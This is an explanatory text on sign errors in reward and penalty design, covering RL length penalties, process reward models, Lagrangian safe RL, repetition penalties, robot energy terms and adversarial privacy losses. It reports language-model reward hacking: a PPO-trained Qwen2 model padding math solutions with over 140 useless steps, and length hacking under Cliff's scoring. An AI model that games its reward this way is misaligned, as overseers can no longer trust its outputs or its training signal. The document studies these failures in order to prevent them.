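### Correct answers that fall below the mean

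Comparison within a group can also discourage correct answers. Suppose three of four responses are correct and score 1 minus length penalties of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, while the fourth is wrong and scores 0. The rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0, with a mean of 0.575. The longest correct answer falls 0.175 below the mean, so the algorithm suppresses it along with the wrong one. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that such cases can arise when a reward combines correctness with auxiliary terms.

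*DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a length penalty moves a correct response's advantage from 1 to −0.17, and argues that this discourages valid reasoning. When every answer in a group is correct, a length penalty is supposed to suppress the longest. The harm comes on hard questions, where long answers may be the only ones that reliably succeed. DRPO's method weakens the learning signal for long correct answers but never makes it negative.

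A larger penalty for wrong answers can have a similar effect. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) gives a correct answer a reward of exp(−αz), where z is its standardized length, and a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. If α = 0.5 and a group has a short correct answer (z = −1), a long correct answer (z = 1) and a wrong one, the correct answers earn 1.65 and 0.61. The long correct answer is above the group mean of 0.42, but it would be below the mean of 0.75 if the wrong answer earned 0.

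Some designers reverse the length term on purpose. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) rewards short responses to easy questions and long responses to hard ones, relative to a reference length. If the reference is the average length of a whole batch, it is often greater than the length of the responses to easy questions. Those responses then earn too large a reward, and the paper reports that they become excessively long. It instead uses an estimate of the best length for each question as the reference.

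### Step scores that reward padding

A reward for the final answer doesn't identify which step of a model's reasoning went wrong. A process reward model is meant to do this by scoring each step between 0 and 1. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of what happens when these scores become part of the reward.

Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was trained on math problems with PPO. Its reward was the sum of the step scores plus a reward for a correct answer. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9. Later steps were an emoji or a single word such as "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return for this solution was 146.42. A step can score at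 most 1 and a correct answer added 5, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

The process reward model gave the padding low scores, but a low score is still positive, so a useless step earns more than no step. This is the simplest form of the sign flip, and it causes the same delay as any other positive reward that an agent can keep collecting.

Gao and colleagues then tested two common remedies on synthetic solutions. They padded a correct solution with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence, and checked whether the padding raised its return. A length penalty failed all three tests. Dividing the scores by the number of steps failed the third, once there were enough copies of the last sentence.

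If each step carries a penalty of 0.1, a copied step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.8. The penalty would have to exceed the score to deter copying, but then necessary steps would lose reward too. The paper's text describes a constant penalty per step, but its formula multiplies the penalty by the step number. Under the formula, copying increases the reward until the accumulated penalty reaches the score. The length penalty is too weak here, and the step score is the term with the wrong sign. Dividing by the number of steps turns the sum into an average, which a model can raise by repeating its best-scoring sentence.

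### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step scores. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η and removes anything positive:

reward for step k = min(scoreₖ − η, 0).

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 receives a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 receives −0.78. Repeating a good step no longer raises the return, and adding nonsense lowers it. As with other rewards that are never positive, the model could avoid these penalties by writing fewer steps, so the reward for a correct answer has to make further steps worthwhile.

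The second change, Delta, pays the difference between neighboring scores. In a solution of K steps,

- step k earns scoreₖ − scoreₖ₊₁ if k is less than K − 1,
- step K − 1 earns its own score,
- step K earns nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer.

For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 followed by a final step, the rewards are 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0. The later scores cancel in the sum, so the total is 0.9, the first step's score, and adding more steps in the middle would not change it. The rewards from any later step onward sum to that step's score. For example, the rewards from the second step onward sum to −0.15 + 0.95 = 0.8.

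Delta uses the same cancellation as potential-based shaping but does not share its guarantee. After the cancellation, shaping leaves the same amount for every choice, while Delta leaves the score of the step the model has just written. Higher-scoring steps therefore get more reinforcement, which is intended because the scores are meant to teach the model.

The method works because PPO credits a step only with rewards from that step onward. Step 3's score lowers the reward for step 2, but that reduction doesn't count against step 3. If it did, step 3's score would cancel out, and only the first step's score would matter.

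By the same algebra, Delta leaves a small incentive to pad, because a model that writes another step before finishing earns that step's score on top of the reward for a correct answer. Clipped scores are never above zero, so applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive. The combination also gave the best accuracy in the main comparison, on the MATH test set.

| Training reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy |
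|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and normalized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% |
| Correct answer and normalized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

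The results support Clip and Delta as a way to prevent the collapse caused by raw step scores, but they give only modest evidence that step scores are worth adding. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the two changes together beat the correct-answer reward by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points on five and trailed it by 0.4 on the sixth. The gains were somewhat larger when the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token.

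Later findings have mostly been consistent with this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that step scores are often better for choosing among finished solutions. During reinforcement learning, however, outcome rewards can outperform step scores, which models may exploit severely.

### Scoring only up to the first mistake

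In *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a second language model, the teacher, reads each wrong response and marks the first mistake. The method treats everything before that mistake as valid and everything after it as invalid, so it doesn't need a score for every step.

Let A_cor and A_inc be the usual GRPO advantages for correct and incorrect responses. Cliff gives each token one of three advantages:

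- A_cor − b in a correct response,
- λA_cor − b before the first mistake in a wrong response,
- A_inc − b from the first mistake onward.

Here λ sets how much credit valid reasoning gets when the answer is wrong, and b is an offset that makes the average over all tokens zero. Suppose two of four responses are correct, all four are 400 tokens long, and the reasoning in the other two goes wrong halfway through.

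| Tokens | λ = 0 (b = 0.25) | λ = 1 (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Wrong responses, before the mistake | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Wrong responses, after the mistake | −1.25 | −1.5 |

With λ = 1, a wrong response has a total advantage of 200 × 0.5 − 200 × 1.5 = −200. Each valid token it adds before the mistake raises the total by 0.5. If b stayed the same, 400 tokens of harmless padding would bring the total to zero, and 800 would raise it to the total of a correct response. With λ = 0, each added token lowers the total by 0.25.

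Han and colleagues derive two conditions that rule out this kind of length hacking. First, a correct response must always have a higher total advantage than a wrong one. This holds if λ is less than the average length of correct responses divided by the maximum length, a ratio of about 0.3 in their training. Second, a wrong response must not gain from a longer valid part, which requires λ ≤ b/A_cor. Since b was about 0.05, λ had to be very small, and they set it to zero.

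They tested three values on math problems with a Qwen3-4B model.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.68% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 63.98% | 1,959 |

The jump in length at λ = 1 fits the analysis, but at λ = 0.5, which is also above both limits, responses were slightly shorter than at λ = 0. The conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary, at least for this model. Han and colleagues say the second condition isn't required for stable training, because a longer valid part may be real progress.

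Both conditions assume that b is positive. When it isn't, even λ = 0 gives no protection. Suppose a group has one correct response of 100 tokens and one wrong response of 400 tokens, with the mistake at token 200. Then b is −0.2, and every token before the mistake gets an advantage of +0.2. Han and colleagues leave such groups out of the analysis of hacking because the overall pressure in them is toward shorter responses. They measure that pressure by how strongly the update favors continuing over stopping. For Cliff, it is proportional to b. For ordinary GRPO, with the loss averaged over all tokens in the group, it is proportional to the average length of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, so this form of GRPO lengthens responses only when the longer ones are more often correct.

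The teacher provides some further protection. It is instructed to count repetitive or incoherent text as a mistake, but never a step that is merely unnecessary or verbose. Copied sentences like those in Gao and colleagues' tests should therefore end the valid part, while new but pointless steps would not. The teacher might also find no mistake in a response that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Cliff treats any such response as wrong from its first token, which Han and colleagues consider necessary for stable training.

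## Constraint multipliers, repetition penalties and adversarial losses

Cliff's protection against padding fails when its offset b is negative. Four other common penalties depend on similar assumptions. A constraint penalty deters cost only while its multiplier is positive, and the original repetition penalty deters repetition only when a token's score is positive. A signed power penalty works as intended only when a robot's motors add energy, and an adversarial loss works as intended only when the classifier does no worse than chance.

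### A negative multiplier rewards the cost

Safe reinforcement learning often starts from a limit rather than a penalty weight. The agent maximizes its expected task return while keeping its expected cost C at or below a limit d. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty,

−λ(C − d),

and adjust λ, the Lagrange multiplier, during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price for violating the constraint, which rises when the cost is over the limit and can fall when it is under. The update in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a safe-learning library, is

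λ ← max(λ + η(C − d), 0),

where η is a step size.

If a programmer leaves out the maximum with zero, the multiplier can become negative. With a limit of 25, a cost of 10, a step size η = 0.05 and a current multiplier λ = 0.5, the next multiplier is 0.5 + 0.05 × (10 − 25) = −0.25. The penalty then becomes +0.25(C − 25), so each extra unit of cost raises the agent's score by 0.25.

The value of the penalty term is a poor guide to this fault, as the next table shows.

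| λ | Term at cost 10 | Term at cost 20 | Effect of the 10 extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +7.5 | +2.5 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | −3.75 | −1.25 | +2.5 |

When cost is below the limit, the term is positive with the correct multiplier and negative with the faulty one. The λd part doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so only −λC affects its choices, and the sign of λ determines whether the agent is penalized or rewarded for cost.

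Without the maximum, λ keeps falling as long as the cost is below 25. It stops changing only when the cost is exactly 25, so the update enforces "equal to 25" instead of "at most 25". An agent that has learned to do its task at a cost of 10 comes under growing pressure to raise it to 25.

A long safe period also delays the response to a later violation. Ten updates at a cost of 10 lower λ from 0.5 to −7. If the cost then jumps to 40, each update raises λ by only 0.75, so λ stays negative and the agent earns a reward for cost during ten rounds over the limit. Overman and Bayati's general algorithm had the same weakness, since a run of harmless actions could take its λ below zero.

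In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) liken the ordinary update of λ to an integral controller, which responds to the accumulated error. They report that its oscillation and overshoot lead agents to violate constraints during training, and they add terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both updates as special cases of a more general controller. Oscillation is a separate problem from the sign flip because it can occur while λ stays positive, but λ has further to return when it is unbounded.

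### Keeping the multiplier at or above zero

OmniSafe's maximum, called a projection, replaces −0.25 with 0 in the example, which removes the penalty while the agent is well under the limit. If the cost later reaches 40, λ rises to 0.75 at the next update.

An exponential update keeps λ positive without a cutoff:

λ ← λ × exp(η(C − d)).

With the same numbers, λ becomes 0.5 × e^(−0.75) = 0.24. Multiplying by a positive number can't change λ's sign, but it can make λ so small that it takes a long time to recover. After 20 updates at a cost of 10, λ would be about 0.00000015 and would need 20 updates at a cost of 40 to return to 0.5. A small minimum value for λ would shorten the recovery.

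The projection has to come after everything else that changes λ. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds a second signal to the update, a score from a vision–language model measured against a reference level. It then takes a step with the Adam optimizer and projects the result to zero or above. A low enough score can reduce λ even when the measured cost exceeds the limit. The projection keeps λ from going negative and rewarding cost, although the penalty may still be weaker than it should be.

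Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound λ from above as well. They point out that for a fixed policy, the exact solution for λ jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit. Their method, SDLA, smooths this jump and can start the penalty early. It adds the average cost to a second average that gives more weight to runs with high returns, and λ becomes positive once the sum exceeds the limit.

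If the average cost is 10 and the weighted average is 20, their sum of 30 exceeds a limit of 25 and triggers a penalty, even though both averages are below the limit. If all runs had equal weight, the penalty would begin at an average cost of 12.5, half the limit. The agent may therefore give up some return that the limit would have allowed. Yu and colleagues derive a bound on this loss for small problems with tabular policies.

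They also tested SDLA with neural networks on HASARD, a benchmark of safety tasks with first-person images. One version earned a higher average reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while meeting the cost limits. All the explicitly bounded multiplier updates described here keep λ at or above zero, so the sign flip is mainly a risk for someone who writes the update from scratch.

### Dividing a negative score

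A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by giving each token a weight of e^score and dividing each weight by the total. Always picking the highest-scoring token tends to produce loops, while random sampling sometimes picks a wrong answer over a right one with a much higher score.

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) proposed a repetition penalty for their 1.63-billion-parameter model. The program divides the score of every token that has already appeared by a factor θ, then picks the token with the highest score. They recommend a θ of about 1.2. The penalty applies only when the model generates text, not during training.

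Dividing a score of 2 by 1.2 gives 1.67, which reduces the token's weight to 72% of its original value, but dividing −2 by 1.2 gives −1.67, which raises the weight to about 1.4 times its original value. The penalty then encourages repetition, and more so at stronger settings. At θ = 2, the weight would be 2.7 times its original value.

Hugging Face's Transformers library copied the division and corrected it in December 2019. In the discussion of the fix, *fix repetition penalty error in modeling_utils.py*, patrickvonplaten (2019) reports that CTRL's own code divided every score regardless of sign. The scores of CTRL and XLM tended to be positive, CTRL's almost always, so the method's designers had little reason to notice. The scores of GPT-2, the original GPT and XLNet tended to be negative, so the penalty raised the probability of the tokens it was meant to suppress.

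The effect grows with the size of the score. A score of −100 becomes −83.3, and the token's weight increases about 17 million times.

The corrected code multiplies negative scores by θ and divides the others. A score of −2 becomes −2.4, and its weight falls to 67% of its previous value. A copy of the library's code from April 2026, in wassname (2026), *hf transformers repetition penalty*, still uses this rule. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-generated text, gives the original formula, which divides negative scores too, although its software may not have followed the printed formula.

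The same mistake appeared in another of the library's settings, which was supposed to end long responses by gradually raising the score of the end token. When that score was negative, the adjustment lowered it and made the response less likely to end. *Fix ExponentialDecayLengthPenalty negative logits issue* (pokjay, 2023) corrected this four years after the repetition fix. The existing test could not have caught the error because, according to Hugging Face's record of the change, the function overwrote the scores that the test used for comparison, and another part of the test compared empty lists.

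### The zero point of the scores is arbitrary

The 2019 fix gives the repetition penalty the right direction, but the penalty's size still depends on where zero happens to fall among the model's scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Training therefore doesn't determine which scores are negative. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) examines the consequences.

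In every row of the table, θ = 1.2 and the repeated token scores 0.5 more than the new one before the penalty, so the two tokens start with the same relative probabilities.

| Repeated token | New token | Repeated token after the corrected penalty | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 | repeated token |
| 12 | 11.5 | 10 | new token |
| −8 | −8.5 | −9.6 | new token |

Hollows tested this by running each of five models twice with the penalty at θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the generated tokens differed, while without the penalty the paired runs were identical. Most of the differences follow from an earlier one, since two texts that have diverged rarely match again.

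The size of the penalty also varies greatly between models. In the 2019 discussion, patrickvonplaten estimated that θ = 1.2 divided a repeated token's probability by 31 on average for CTRL and by about 7 × 10²⁰ for GPT-2. He favored subtracting a constant from the score instead, which has the same effect wherever zero lies, but the library kept the rule that depends on the sign. In 2023, tysam-code, in *[Bug] Suggested Fixes for mathematical inaccuracy in llama_sample_repetition_penalty function*, raised the problem with the zero point for llama.cpp, another widely used program. According to Hollows, the project closed the issue without acting on it.

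Even with the right sign, the penalty can harm output that needs repetition. JSON, a data format, uses the same braces, commas and quotation marks repeatedly. Hollows asked a 7-billion-parameter coding model for JSON that matched 200 real specifications. The share of valid outputs was 97% without the penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. Ollama, a program for running models locally, uses θ = 1.1 by default.

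One remedy is to convert the scores to log-probabilities before applying the penalty. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the corrected rule always multiplies and always lowers the token's probability. CTRL's original division would always have raised it. In Hollows's tests, the conversion removed the dependence on the zero point and restored valid JSON to 97% at θ = 1.3. Part of that recovery comes from a weaker penalty. On six of seven models, no log-probability setting up to 10 suppressed repetition as much as the usual penalty did at 1.3. Subtracting a constant also works with any zero point and can suppress repetition more strongly.

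*LZ Penalty* (2025) reports that recent frontier chat models largely don't need a repetition penalty, even when the program always picks the most likely token. The remaining risk is mostly in weaker models and in software that turns the penalty on by default.

### Rewarding a robot for braking

Robot designers often penalize energy use through mechanical power, a joint's torque times its velocity. Power is positive when the motor pushes in the direction the joint is moving and negative when it brakes. If a joint turns at 4 radians per second against a braking torque of 10 newton-meters, its power is −40 watts, and a penalty term of −β × power adds 40β to the reward.

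*Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) uses this signed form, summed over the power of 12 motors. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) still uses it for a firefighting robot. There are two common ways to remove the positive values.

| Joint behavior | Signed | Absolute value | Clamped at zero |
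|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes at 40 W | −40β | −40β | −40β |
| Brakes at 40 W | +40β | −40β | 0 |
| One pushes at 40 W, another brakes at 40 W | 0 | −80β | −40β |
| Holds a load without moving | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signed form is less dangerous than the second row suggests. By conservation of energy, the total signed work of the motors equals the robot's gain in mechanical energy plus the energy lost to friction and impacts. On flat ground, a walking robot ends each stride with about the same energy it started with, so its signed work roughly equals its losses and the term is a net penalty. The reward for braking a leg only cancels part of the earlier penalty for speeding it up, much as later rewards cancel earlier penalties in potential-based shaping. The 2021 paper found its energy-based reward critical for learning realistic gaits, so the signed form can work in practice.

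The cancellation leaves a surplus reward when energy comes from a source other than the motors. A 12-kilogram robot that climbs down 1 meter loses about 118 joules of potential energy. If its motors absorb half of this by braking and impacts absorb the rest, the penalty adds 59β to the return. This usefully favors soft landings, but it also scores a downhill route higher than an equally useful flat one.

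Simulator errors can also create energy. If the simulated contact between foot and ground pushes the leg back too hard, a policy can earn reward on every step by braking the joints against that push. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) takes the absolute value of the work to stop a policy from earning reward through errors in simulated contact. It doesn't report that a robot had learned to do this.

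Read literally, the 2022 formula sums the joints' power before taking the absolute value, so two joints working against each other at 40 and −40 watts would incur no penalty. Taking the absolute value for each joint before summing gives −80β, as in the table.

The absolute form discourages braking as strongly as pushing, even though some braking is part of efficient walking. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, note that the human knee mostly absorbs energy. They trained a humanoid robot under tilted gravity, which acts like a gentle downhill slope, and temporarily discouraged only positive work (the clamped form). In the last stage of training, the robot learned to walk under normal gravity without this guidance. Across five training runs, the method reduced the mechanical energy needed to travel a given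 distance by 6.8% to 15.2%, depending on speed, mainly through less positive work. They attribute part of the reduction to the tilt based on their comparisons, so the result doesn't test the clamped form alone.

The choice resembles the one between signed, absolute and truncated side-effect penalties. Clamping seems the better default when braking neither recharges the battery nor strains the joints, and the absolute value is safer when braking wears out the hardware. Neither penalizes the case in the last row of the table, where a motor draws current to hold a load but does no mechanical work. The firefighting robot has a separate penalty on squared torque for this case. That penalty also offsets some of the reward for braking, by an amount that depends on the two weights.

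### Confident wrong answers still reveal the attribute

Adversarial losses are meant to remove private information from data. One network, the encoder, turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network uses the representation for the intended task, such as recognizing a face. A classifier is trained to predict a sensitive attribute from the same representation, and the encoder is trained to make the classifier fail.

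In the common version, the encoder minimizes the task loss minus the classifier's loss times a weight α. The classifier's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the attribute's true value. The encoder's loss therefore keeps falling as p approaches zero, even though hiding an evenly split binary attribute only requires bringing p to 0.5.

The table assumes that the classifier gives the same p on every example.

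| Probability of the true value | Classifier's loss | Accuracy, inverting the answers if that helps | Distance from a 50–50 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100% | 0.64 |

Moving the classifier from chance to assigning 1% probability to the true attribute value lowers the encoder's loss by another 3.9α. But anyone who inverts the classifier's answers then gets the attribute right every time, so the term rewards the leak it was meant to prevent. For two-valued attributes, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) treats accurate and inverted predictions alike, measuring worst-case unfairness with an adversary that is best at predicting either the attribute or its opposite.

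The leak can be harder to notice with three or more possible values. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) compares two predictions when the first of three values is true. One gives the values probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and the other gives each 0.33. Both give the true value the same probability, so they have the same loss, but the uneven prediction carries more information because it makes the second value less likely than the third.

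An optimal classifier removes the encoder's incentive to push the classifier's accuracy below chance. Roy and Boddeti prove that, for a fixed encoder, the best classifier outputs the true probability of each attribute value given the representation. This classifier could always answer 50–50, so its average loss on an evenly split attribute can't exceed 0.69. It reaches 0.69 only when the representation contains no information about the attribute. If the encoder reverses a signal, the optimal classifier reverses its answer too. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) uses the optimal adversary's error to bound how well anyone could infer the attribute.

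Real classifiers learn in small steps and can lag behind the encoder. Suppose the sign of one number in the representation reveals the attribute, and the classifier has learned to assign 99% probability to the true value. If the encoder reverses that sign on every example, the classifier's loss jumps from 0.01 to 4.6, but the number still reveals as much as before. Once the classifier has relearned the rule, the encoder can gain by reversing the sign again.

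Roy and Boddeti found a similar cycle in a small model with one weight for each of the three networks. With the task network's weight held at zero, the encoder and the classifier circled the point where the attribute is hidden without settling there. Roy and Boddeti warn that when training stops away from this point, minimizing the probability that the classifier assigns to the attribute's true value can produce the most revealing classifier output.

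Their alternative trains the encoder toward uniform confusion by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the classifier's output to an even split, shown in the last column of the table. The minimum is at chance, so the encoder is penalized as much when the classifier is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right. In the same small model, this version settled at the point where the attribute is hidden. The encoder's loss also doesn't require the true attribute, which helps when the labels are missing or private.

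Even with the uniform target, an encoder could bring a weak classifier to 50–50 by moving the information into a part of the representation that the classifier ignores. Roy and Boddeti therefore froze the encoder after training and taught a new classifier to recover the attribute. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy, where lower is better, alongside results for the version that maximizes the classifier's error during encoder training.

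| Data and sensitive attribute | Attribute accuracy, maximum error | Attribute accuracy, uniform target | Task accuracy, maximum error | Task accuracy, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, color | 70% | 63% | not given | not given |
| German credit records, gender | 80.2% | 72.7% | 74.4% | 86.3% |
| Adult income records, gender | 67.7% | 65.5% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Faces, direction of light | 57% | 40% | 89% | 89% |

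Training with the uniform target leaked less information in all four tests, and it didn't reduce task accuracy in the tests where Roy and Boddeti report it. But 40% is still twice the chance rate for five directions, and the comparison figures for the faces come from earlier papers. The results also don't include how often the classifier fell below chance during training, so steadier learning may account for some of the improvement.

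An even split is the natural target only when the values are equally common. If 80% of the people in a dataset share one value, a classifier that learns nothing from the representation should predict 80–20. A 50–50 target would then reward the encoder for moving a lagging classifier away from a prediction that already revealed nothing, so the overall proportions are a better target. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) also uses a uniform target but argues that it isn't enough for private attributes, and that the loss should account for how similar the classes are.

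## How to check the sign of a penalty

Roy and Boddeti measured the leak in their representations by training a new classifier at the end. A designer can find most sign flips sooner and with less work. The simplest checks need only the formula, and the more demanding ones need a small model of the task, some scripted episodes or a training run.

### Range, neutral point and slope

A designer can work out a penalty term's range, neutral value and slope on paper. The range is the set of values the term can take across all inputs the sensors can produce. The neutral value is the term's value for an agent that does nothing wrong, often one that stands still. The slope is the direction the term moves as the target behavior increases.

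The first version of the delivery robot's speed penalty, −(velocity − 2), fails all three checks. If the robot can move at up to 6 meters per second in either direction, the term ranges from −4 to +8. At a standstill it is +2, so a robot that never moves gets as much reward in five seconds as it would for a delivery. Driving forward faster lowers the term, as it should, but reversing faster raises it.

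A failed check doesn't always mean a serious fault. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving policies, rewards cars for staying aligned with the lane. The reward falls as a car turns away from the lane, but it is positive for any aligned car, even a parked one. At the largest weight in the training range, parking earns 0.0000625 per second. A separate time penalty applies only to cars that are moving or accelerating, so it doesn't offset the reward for parking. But reaching the goal earns 1, and a car would have to stay parked for 16,000 seconds, about four and a half hours, to earn as much.

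This check takes minutes and finds most sign flips in the penalty term. It misses flips in the return and in the update, which can occur even when the term is negative on every step.

### Indifference points

The next check compares the returns of whole episodes. Knox and colleagues choose a safe default that the agent can always achieve, such as staying parked, and a risky alternative that can succeed or fail. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which both choices have the same expected return:

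G(default) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure).

The highest risk of failure the agent accepts, 1 − p, is therefore

(G(success) − G(default)) / (G(success) − G(failure)).

Suppose a car's reward is 10 for arriving, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Setting out then has a higher expected reward than staying parked if the chance of a crash is below 10/110, or one trip in eleven (9.1%).

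To compare this with accident statistics, Knox and colleagues assume that each crash happens halfway through a trip, so the car covers p/(1 − p) + 0.5 trips per collision. In the example, that is 10.5 trips, or 105 kilometers if each trip is 10 kilometers long. To require a million kilometers per collision, the designer would need a crash penalty of about a million. To compare the car with drunk teenage drivers, Knox and colleagues multiplied the crash rate of American 16- and 17-year-olds by 37.

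The formula also shows which way each penalty pushes. Suppose a penalty for time spent parked lowers the default return to −5.

| Change | Accepted crash risk |
|---|---|
| None | 13.6% |
| Double the crash penalty | 7.1% |
| Double the parking penalty | 18.2% |

The crash penalty has the right sign but may be too weak. The parking penalty makes the car accept more danger, and a larger penalty makes it accept even more. If parking returned less than −100, the car would prefer a certain crash to parking and there would be no indifference point, as with seven of the nine driving rewards discussed earlier.

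Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of this calculation because they regard it as part of the learning method rather than the task. An agent that discounts may accept a different level of risk, so a designer should repeat the calculation with the learner's discount factor, γ.

### Eight sanity checks for a reward function

Comparing returns covers two of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

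| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving rather than an outcome, with no guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same |
| 2. Wrong preference order | People agree that one trip is better, but the other has the higher return |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people accept |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents repeat an unwanted behavior that the reward encourages |
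| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until one learning algorithm behaved well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward function, the ending conditions, the discount factor or the length of a time step |

The fourth suggested check is to take an episode with the unwanted behavior and edit out only that behavior. If the original episode has a higher return than the edited one, the reward probably contains a loophole.

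Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen included reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Some rewards favored staying near the center of the lane or passing other vehicles. One penalized lane changes, which would also discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. They studied eight of the 13 in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policies.

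Missing details can make a sign check impossible. The earlier calculation for CARLA's sidewalk penalty depended on the discount factor and the time step, and the paper gave neither in full. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one specified the reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step.

Tuning a reward by trial and error can also hide a sign flip. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they saw no blatant loopholes. But a reward tuned for one algorithm and one set of roads may fail with others. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found many driving rewards poorly formulated and called for a framework to validate them.

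### Loops and pairs of paths in a small model

Some sign flips depend on how an agent can move between states, so the designer needs a small model of the task, for which a dozen states are often enough. The model lists the states, the possible moves and the value of the penalty term for each move.

If rewards are not discounted, the designer can search for loops on which the term has a positive total. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds such loops once the term's signs are reversed. In the row of four positions with the one-sided bonus, it finds the loop of one step right and one step back.

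With discounting, this search raises false alarms, because a harmless potential-based term can add up to a positive total on a loop. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes a comparison that avoids the problem. It measures the difference between the discounted totals of two two-step paths with the same start and end. For potential-based shaping, this difference is always zero.

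The table applies this to the household robot, which can reach the kitchen in two steps over either the rug or the bare floor. The floor route totals 0 in every case, and γ is 0.99.

| Penalty term | Total over the rug | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −5 for stepping onto the rug | −5 | Deters crossing |
| Potential of −50 on the rug | −49.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 0 | None |
| −5 for stepping on, +8 for stepping off | −5 + 0.99 × 8 = +2.92 | Rewards crossing |

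The third term has flipped sign in the return.

A difference of zero for every such pair proves that a term is potential-based only if any two moves from the same state can continue to a common next state. If an agent chooses once between two corridors that never meet, there are no pairs to compare, so the term could favor the dangerous corridor and still pass the test.

### Solving for a potential and inspecting the remainder

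Jenner and colleagues also prove that any reward function on a finite model splits into a potential-based part and a remainder. Many splits are possible, but only one minimizes the remainder's weighted sum of squares, and the designer can find it with ordinary least squares. Since the potential-based part can't change the optimal policy, any lasting deterrent must be in the remainder.

CARLA's sidewalk penalty subtracts 2 when the car drives fully onto the sidewalk and adds 2 when it leaves. With γ = 0.99, a potential of 0 on the road and −2 on the sidewalk reproduces almost all of this. The remainder is −0.02 for each step that ends on the sidewalk and 0 for every other step, so the penalty is a hundred times weaker, as in the earlier calculation.

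The least-squares solution instead gives potentials of about +1 on the road and −1 on the sidewalk. Its remainder is about +0.01 for staying on the road and −0.01 for staying on the sidewalk, so the gap is still 0.02. A positive remainder on one move therefore proves little, and the designer has to compare the remainders for the target behavior and the alternative.

For tasks with too many states to list, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses a neural network as the potential. The network is trained to make the remaining reward simple, for example by bringing most values close to zero. Jenner and Gleave tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where the only reward was 1 at the goal. They disguised the reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and the method recovered something close to the original each time.

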